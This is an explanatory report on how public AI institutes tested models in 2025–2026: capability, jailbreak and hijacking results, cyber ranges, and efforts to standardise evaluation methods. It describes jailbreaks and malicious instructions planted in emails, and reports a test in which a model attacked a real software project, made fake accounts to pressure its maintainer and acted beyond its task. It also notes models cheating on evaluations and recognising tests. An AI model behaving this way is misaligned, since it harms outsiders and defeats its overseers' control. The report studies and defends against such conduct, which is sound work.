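By the end of 2026, public institutes had published enough tests of AI models to show what such bodies can do. Their tests measure four things. Capability is what a model can do, such as breaking into a server. Security is how well a system resists attacks, such as hijacking an agent or persuading a model to ignore its safeguards. Safety concerns the harm a model does or helps with, including harm nobody asked for. Commercial competitiveness covers price, popularity and rank among rivals. A single assessment can measure all four.

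### DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the US centre has focused its published assessments on Chinese models whose weights are public. Its staff can download these models and run them on their own servers without asking the developers.

In September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions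 planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

Two months later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek then released V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

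CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed itself to the suite in advance, so that it could not pick tests by their results. DeepSeek could hardly have trained on two of them. One was PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, and which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, that few outsiders have seen. Six of the nine show the pattern:

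| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

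Every model scores near the top of the scale on the first two rows, so those tests can no longer separate them. The tests in the last three rows separate them clearly. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. Much of the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek may have chosen tests on which its model does well, or trained on material similar to the public tests, and CAISI's results fit either explanation.

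CAISI combined the benchmarks using the simplest version of the equation for ability and difficulty that AI 800-3 recommends. It scored each model on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

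A lag expressed in months depends on how the testers weight the fields they test. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, but an official worried only about hacking has no reason to count school mathematics. V4 Pro's hacking score is also less direct than its other scores, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest.

CAISI also compared DeepSeek's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that had similar ability and did not cost much more per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost for tasks that both models solved ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. This reversed the 2025 finding on cost.

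### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Another Beijing company, Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It was closer to the frontier in hacking, at about the level of Opus 4.6, released in February.

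To test GLM-5.2 fairly, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to rule out faults in its setup. It also used the company's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond (standard error 2.0 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% (standard error 1.5 points), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On PortBench they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap many times larger than its margin of error, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

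GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in its simulated office and planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked it. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks against a particular model by trying one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

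The model's safeguards depended on whether a request looked malicious. CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a working attack on a known software flaw, the model never refused in up to 300 messages per task. Nothing in those tasks was openly malicious, and security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. The refusal rate on openly malicious requests is therefore a poor guide to how much help the model would give an attacker who hid their intent.

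The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even if it helped nobody.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any. That is the right comparison for someone who downloads GLM-5.2's weights, but it doesn't describe Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, so even GLM-5.2's good results show only how hard it is to misuse through prompts alone.

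Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after CAISI published these findings, and NIST has since added the model to the centre's series. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested it and reported on 30 October that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own claim on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company wrote that it had kept the same base model and that every gain came from later training.

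Z.ai had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so in July the public institutes were the main source on the model's hacking ability. But an official who relied on their July figures in late August would have underestimated the hacking ability of Z.ai's newest model by more than half. Developers can now add a dangerous ability without training a new model from scratch, so an institute that takes a month over each assessment will often describe the previous version.

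### Joint British and American tests

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. According to UK AISI, they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results that November and December. The tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model with the company's consent.

Their joint test in July 2026 was faster, and it covered a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments could therefore learn roughly how good the model was at hacking before anyone could download the weights.

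The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can and earns marks for each stage it reaches. The lowest stages include crashing the program, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the highest stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

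If the 41 flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The figure for GLM-5.2 is also uncertain, because CAISI had scored the same model at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month. The two scores differ by about a third of the lead that the institutes measured for Kimi K3, so details of the setup can matter considerably when models are close.

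The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
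|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The result still distinguishes Kimi K3 from a model that succeeds seven times in ten, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The single success also shows that a model anyone would soon be able to download could attack a small, weakly defended company network without further help once someone had told it to and given it initial access.

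UK AISI and CAISI stated the limits of their tests. The range has no defenders, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path through the network. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests on it, so its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could get from each product. Kimi K3 needed no such adjustment, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

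### What the British institute has learned about trends

UK AISI publishes findings on both American and Chinese models, and has tested enough of them to follow changes over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first broad account and drew on two years of evaluations. Models succeeded at beginner-level hacking tasks about half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. The institute also tested models on simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, and their success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These tasks measure whether a model could replicate under test conditions, not whether it would try.

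AISI estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then tracks the longest tasks that models can finish alone. In the December report, that length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found it doubling every few months, with the newest models above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of those models. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute gave it 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in subjects such as cryptography and attacks on websites. GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

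Part of a trend like this can come from the tests themselves. Institutes usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and UK AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the most capable models seem to improve. It also found cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. These findings make the exact doubling time doubtful, but ability is still clearly rising, since a model that completes a 32-step attack has gone further than one that stops at step 11.

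The institute has also measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow tasks and cyber ranges, and found that the two open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was level in hacking with a model four months older, which falls in the same range. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek also covered subjects other than hacking. Similar figures from two institutes with partly different tests are better evidence than either result alone.

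If the gap is about half a year, defenders have about that long between the first sign of a new hacking ability in a closed model and its appearance in a model that anyone can run without restrictions.

### Testing that led to a repair

Some of the institutes' most useful work finds weaknesses that companies can fix, rather than ranking models. In September 2025 UK AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. The companies gave its testers access to their systems before and after release, and the testers looked for ways past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the testers found a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) that disguised the exchange so the company's filters did not recognise it. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack instead of blocking only the one example.

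This is a security result in the strict sense. A public institute was well placed to get it because specialists could spend weeks on one system, and Anthropic could tell them how the safeguards worked without publishing the details. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker because it comes mainly from the company that made it.

Later tests suggest that such work makes attacks harder but not impossible. In its trends report, the institute said its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. However, the time they needed rose about fortyfold, from minutes to hours, between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the need for hours of expert work is no longer a reliable barrier.

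### Should one assessment cover security and competition?

The American assessments put quite different findings side by side:

| Finding | What it measures | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's progress through a simulated network | Capability | How soon companies must prepare for such attacks |
| GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking | Security | Whether an agency may let the model read its email |
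| GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions | Safety, in the sense of misuse | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost per solved task | Commercial competitiveness | Which model to buy |
| DeepSeek's lag of eight months | Capability, and national rank | Trade and research policy |

The criticism is that readers may draw a single verdict from findings about different things. The 2025 headline about DeepSeek's "shortcomings and risks" covered findings that models were easier to hijack, which endangers users, and that models cost more to run, which does not. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as showing that American AI dominates. The centre's mandate also invites suspicion of bias, because NIST gives it the job of assessing "the state of international AI competition" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards,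 alongside its work on security. The choice of models adds to that suspicion, since the centre's assessments since 2025 have focused on Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison.

There is still a good argument for reporting the results together, because the damage a model could do depends on its abilities, its safeguards and how many people use it. Missing safeguards are a minor problem in a model that can barely write a working program, but they matter a great deal in one that is skilled, free to download and cheap to run. Price and popularity are therefore evidence about exposure, and a security assessment would be incomplete without them.

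CAISI also published results that go against American interests often enough to suggest that it did not choose its numbers for effect. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, and that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack. CAISI's framing is weaker than its measurements. An institute can publish all these findings in one document if it draws a separate conclusion from each and says which ones concern danger.

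In the American assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI tested whether the models could carry out attacks, whether they would agree to do so, and whether someone could trick them into it. It did not test whether they would attack anyone they had not been asked to attack. The British institute accidentally got evidence on that question.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a routine evaluation of hacking ability on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The agents had internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In pursuit of its task, the model tried a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI concluded that no harm had resulted. In its incident report, it described "sustained,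 unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Like the Kimi K3 testers, the institute had turned the safeguards off to measure the most a model can do. Internet access also makes a test more realistic, since human attackers have it. These conditions make a capability test informative but also dangerous, and the danger grows with the ability being tested.

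Containment had already looked difficult in April, when the institute placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what it could learn from inside. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

After the incident, the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and published the results on 23 October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked the model about such an attack separately from the task, the model often answered that it would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the scenario and remarked more often that they were in a test.

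Together, the first two findings make ignorance a less likely explanation. If a model can judge an action harmful when asked but still takes it while pursuing a goal, giving the model more information won't help much. This evidence isn't proof, however, because the model may not have believed the warning that the person was real and could have treated it as part of the exercise.

The result for the newer models is harder to interpret, since a model may hold back because it has recognised a test. In an invented example, an old model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and never mentions a test. A new model attacks in 10 of 100 runs, but it mentions being in a test in 60 of them and never attacks in those 60. It therefore attacks in 10 of the other 40 runs, or 25%. When the runs that mention a test are excluded, the attack rate falls from 40% to 25% rather than to 10%. Even this may overstate the improvement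 if the new model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. A replay can't show how the newer models would act in a situation they took for real.

It also cannot show how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary customers, who use it with the safeguards on and mostly for other work. The problem extends beyond one company. In September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October the institute described changes to the security of its own testing and what work remained.

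### The American practices for incidents in testing

The American government responded to such events on 16 October 2026, three months after the British incident and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The testing centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the NSA announced it through its new Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that break the operator's rules or controls without instructions to do so from the operator or an attacker.

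The definition covers cases that fall between accident prevention and defence against adversaries. A control incident originates from an AI system, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, so an agent that breaks into another organisation's network causes both. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorised payments or sending unauthorised messages to outsiders. If an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, that would not count as a control incident, because somebody instructed it. The agencies also define a near-miss, so that organisations can learn from failures that stop short of an incident.

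They set out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves are sound and secure.
- Respond: preserve and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- Report: coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

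Most of the technical advice is familiar from computer security, but with stricter assumptions. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict it to a list of approved network addresses where possible, and send its traffic through a monitored gateway. They should limit communication between agents to prevent unintended coordination. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and have a way to stop the agents quickly.

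One of the practices is to give agents clear instructions about the limits of the task. The British replay suggests that operators should not rely heavily on this, since information about the target did not change the rate of attacks. A list of approved addresses works however the model interprets its instructions. It makes the test somewhat less realistic, but an institute can partly make up for this by building copies of the outside services inside the test.

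The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, stressed that the practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. The agencies left a common scale for incident severity to later work. Without one, two organisations may disagree about whether an event was serious enough to report.

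Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask operators to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them afterwards, but both steps depend on the operator. The maintainer of a small software project who receives a suspicious contribution from a stranger has no way of knowing that an AI agent sent it, or which laboratory to call.

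## From shared methods to standards and certification

In July 2026, public testers gave GLM-5.2 two different scores on the same hacking benchmark. When two models' scores differ, anyone comparing them needs to know whether the difference comes from the models or from the testers. Public institutes have therefore been trying to agree on how to test, and some advisers also want to base official approvals on agreed tests.

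### Methods, guidelines, frameworks, standards and certificates

People often call all of these "standards", but they come from different bodies and prove different things.

| | Who issues it | Example | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research method | Any researcher | Running each test question ten times and averaging the scores | The tester got the result in a way that others can repeat |
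| Guideline | A public agency or group of experts | NIST's draft advice on benchmarks, AI 800-2 | The tester took the recommended steps |
| Voluntary framework | Usually a public agency | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation has a process for handling risks |
| Formal standard | A standards body, by consensus | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | The organisation meets the stated requirements, if its claim is true |
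| Certificate | A certification company | A certificate of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 | An outsider checked that claim and accepted it at the time |

The wording of a formal standard determines what a claim of conformity means. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains the ISO and IEC convention, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks advice and "may" marks something the standard permits. A company that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" but can ignore every "should". None of these words creates a legal duty by itself.

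A certificate is only as informative as the requirements behind it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, for example how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to this standard. The certificate is some evidence of how Anthropic organises its work, but it provides very little about whether a particular Claude model would break into a server.

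### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum where public testers seek agreement. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although the American and British institutes spend much of their time testing Chinese models.

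The members confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on measurement at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom then became coordinator for 2026. The United States also has political aims for the group. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its testing centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

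In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in normal use
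- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget
- report each evaluation separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- estimate uncertainty, and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these, but the members left five more contentious questions open. They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what to do first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models. The last question matters a great deal if NAIAC was right that safety depends on the system and its setting.

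UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that three members offered when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. The French institute proposed starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as weapons datasets and working jailbreaks. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. These are the views of individual institutes, and the Network has not adopted them as common practice.

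### Why three institutes got different scores for one model

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, and the first shows most clearly why agreement on methods matters. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

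All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. When the teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together, they found two causes. They had set different limits on how much text the model could produce, and their software extracted the final answer from that text in different ways. A model that reasons well still gets no marks if it runs out of space before it reaches an answer, or if it writes the right answer where the marking program fails to find it.

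After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. For reasons unrelated to the model, the first test had put its error rate at 10.1%, more than two and a half times the corrected rate of 3.8%.

The second disagreement was of another kind. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the United Kingdom scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (P, how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (R, how much of the correct answer the model gave):

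F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the right answer is two words long and the model gives those two words plus two others, its precision is 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 67%. Telling a model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams had given it basic instructions, and Singapore had added four worked examples. The British and American scores differed because the British team had tested the model with little help and the American team with a lot, not because anyone had made a mistake, so debugging could not make them agree. The institutes' remedy was to report a range of results across different prompts.

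### From single answers to agents

In February 2025 the institutes published a second exercise, on testing in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was the largest and covered AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States is not listed among them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

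The fraud and leakage strand used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better of the two agents passed no more than about 57% of the tasks in any language, and the other no more than about 35%. The highest pass rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were around 99%, though that exercise used different models and topics.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as failing if it carried out a harmful request, even partly, or if it refused a harmless one. On tasks with vague instructions, an agent could also fail because it didn't manage to use its tools. A pass rate of 57% therefore does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 43% of cases. A laboratory that counted only harmful actions would report a much better safety score for the same behaviour, so testers have to agree on what counts as a failure as well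 as on the questions.

Institutions also have to agree on who marks the answers. In one evaluation, two language models judged the answers, and people then checked their verdicts. One model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages the models were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Two institutions using different judges could easily report different safety scores for the same agent.

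In the hacking strand, the British, European and Australian teams began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made one model do worse but hardly affected the other. Testing both at the same temperature would be consistent, but it could put the first model at a disadvantage. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

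### What the Network now recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first full guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. It resolves the problem from the reading test by separating how evaluators mark outputs from how they produce them. Evaluators should always mark outputs in the same way, but whether they should also produce them in the same way depends on the question. Identical prompts suit a test of the prompt, while an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should find the prompt that works best for each model.

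A tester who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to the questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that the tester doesn't look at until the final run.

Scoring the model only on questions that weren't used for tuning makes the result less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, reserving a quarter for the final score leaves 50. If the model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 5.5 points for all 200. The Network treats the percentages for this split as a rule of thumb, and on a large benchmark the tuning set can be a much smaller share.

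The guidance leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed most fully on the kind of test that is easiest to automate. This is a sensible place to start, but it covers few of the dangers they worry about most. They plan to address agents next.

### The steps in NIST AI 800-2

Much of the Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US testing centre's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, buy or test AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft reflects the centre's work with leading American developers. The advice has three stages, and an office that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits might follow them like this.

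1. **Define the objective and choose benchmarks.** The office decides whether it wants to know how good the answers usually are or how bad they can get. It then looks for a test with questions like those its clients ask. A general knowledge test would be easier to find but would tell it less.
2. **Implement and run the test.** Staff fix the prompts, tools, scoring rule and number of attempts, write the code, keep track of each run and look for bugs. The protocol should allow fair comparisons and resemble real use at an affordable cost, and these aims can conflict.
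3. **Analyse and report.** Staff calculate the uncertainty, for which NIST AI 800-3 offers methods. They share details and, where possible, results for individual questions, and they limit their claims to what the test supports. "The chatbot answered 88% of these 300 questions correctly" is such a claim, while "the chatbot is reliable" is not.

Princeton University researchers liked this structure but thought the draft focused too much on accuracy. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with a server fault but failed when the same request was worded differently. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording, ask agents how confident they are, and report how severe the failures were. An office that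 let a chatbot pay out benefits would want to know the severity, because a spelling mistake and a wrongful payment count equally in an average.

Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the centre had not announced a final version by early December. But the Network had used the draft as a basis for its own guidance within six months.

### Early drafts of formal standards

NIST cannot issue an international standard by itself. In the American system private organisations lead the work, and experts negotiate until they reach consensus, which can take years. In March 2025 NIST began the "zero drafts" project, an experiment meant to shorten the process. Its staff choose a topic after asking for suggestions, publish an outline, collect comments and write as complete a draft as they can. They then hand it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST also hopes to involve people who don't usually sit on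 standards committees.

One of the pilot's two topics is how to document AI models and datasets for the public. Amironesei and Dunietz published a full draft on this topic in July 2026. The final version will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, the usual negotiations follow, and from then on NIST will be "just one voice among many".

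The other topic is testing. NIST has published an outline for a general framework that would help organisations work out what to test and how, without prescribing particular methods. Neither draft is a standard yet, so no company can conform to either.

### Two ways to attach decisions to tests

NAIAC proposed a more direct use of tests in the report it drafted for the Trump administration in January 2025. It recommended a framework for evaluating AI models that "builds on the success" of FedRAMP, MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. A provider goes through one assessment against a common list of security controls, and other agencies can then reuse the result.

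An AI version of FedRAMP is attractive because dozens of agencies may want the same chatbot and few have anyone who can test it. But many FedRAMP controls concern things an assessor can inspect directly, such as whether a service encrypts its data or requires a second password. A model's chance of giving bad advice is harder to inspect because it depends on what people ask, and a developer can change the model's behaviour overnight. FedRAMP already handles AI products sold as cloud services, but it assesses how secure the service is, not how good or harmful the model's answers are. NAIAC's description of FedRAMP as a success was also generous, since companies had long complained that the process was slow and expensive.

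NAIAC voted to finalise its report in March 2025, shortly before most members' terms ended, according to Nextgov's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The closest the government has come to the proposal seems to be a more modest step in March 2026, when the US testing centre agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to evaluate AI.

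The work focuses on USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try out models for tasks such as writing code and summarising documents before their agency decides what to buy. The centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, MeriTalk reported. It will also help write guidelines for tests before deployment and supply tools to measure performance afterwards, according to ExecutiveGov.

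A service needs FedRAMP authorisation before agencies can use it, whereas the USAi agreement gives buyers better information and leaves the choice to them. GSA describes the aim as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Speed and security will sometimes conflict, for instance when a useful model needs another month of testing.

### Do common methods make results useful?

The case for all this work has two steps: common methods make results comparable, and comparable results help buyers and regulators to decide.

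There is good evidence for the first step. On the mathematics test, joint debugging cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.5 points to 1.6. A rule that sets a minimum score makes little sense unless it also specifies the test method. On the reading test, which lacked a common method, a model required to score at least 80 would have passed in the American laboratory and failed in the other two. A seller would also have an incentive to hire whichever laboratory used the prompts that produced the highest scores.

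The second step is less certain, because laboratories can get the same results from a test that measures the wrong thing. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer service tasks, and Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task while mishandling private data. Two laboratories that scored only task completion could have agreed on every score without detecting the mishandled data.

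One common test could not serve both a buyer interested in ordinary use and a regulator worried about skilled attackers. There is also little evidence so far that AI standards achieve what their supporters expect. A NIST report outlines a way to find out, by tracing the steps from a standard to its intended effects. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* notes that AI standards often lack clear metrics.

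### Three objections

Critics worry that early standards will entrench weak methods. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, while leading AI models now go out of date in months. The testing centre's own assessment of the field supports the critics. NIST wrote that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The Network's quick use of AI 800-2 suggests that even a draft can become entrenched.

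NIST has responded by standardising less. Its draft on documentation covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems, because it considers practice there too immature. In August 2026 it published another draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which helps organisations design tests for their own needs instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". This reduces the risk of fixing a bad method in place, but if every organisation designs its own test, the results are no longer comparable, and standards were meant to make them so.

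A reasonable compromise is to standardise reports before tests. Requiring reports to state the prompt, the text limit, the scoring rule and the model version would not commit anyone to a bad benchmark, and would have given the three institutes in the 2024 exercise a good idea of where to look for their differences. Agencies could keep the tests themselves in guidelines, which they can revise without an international negotiation.

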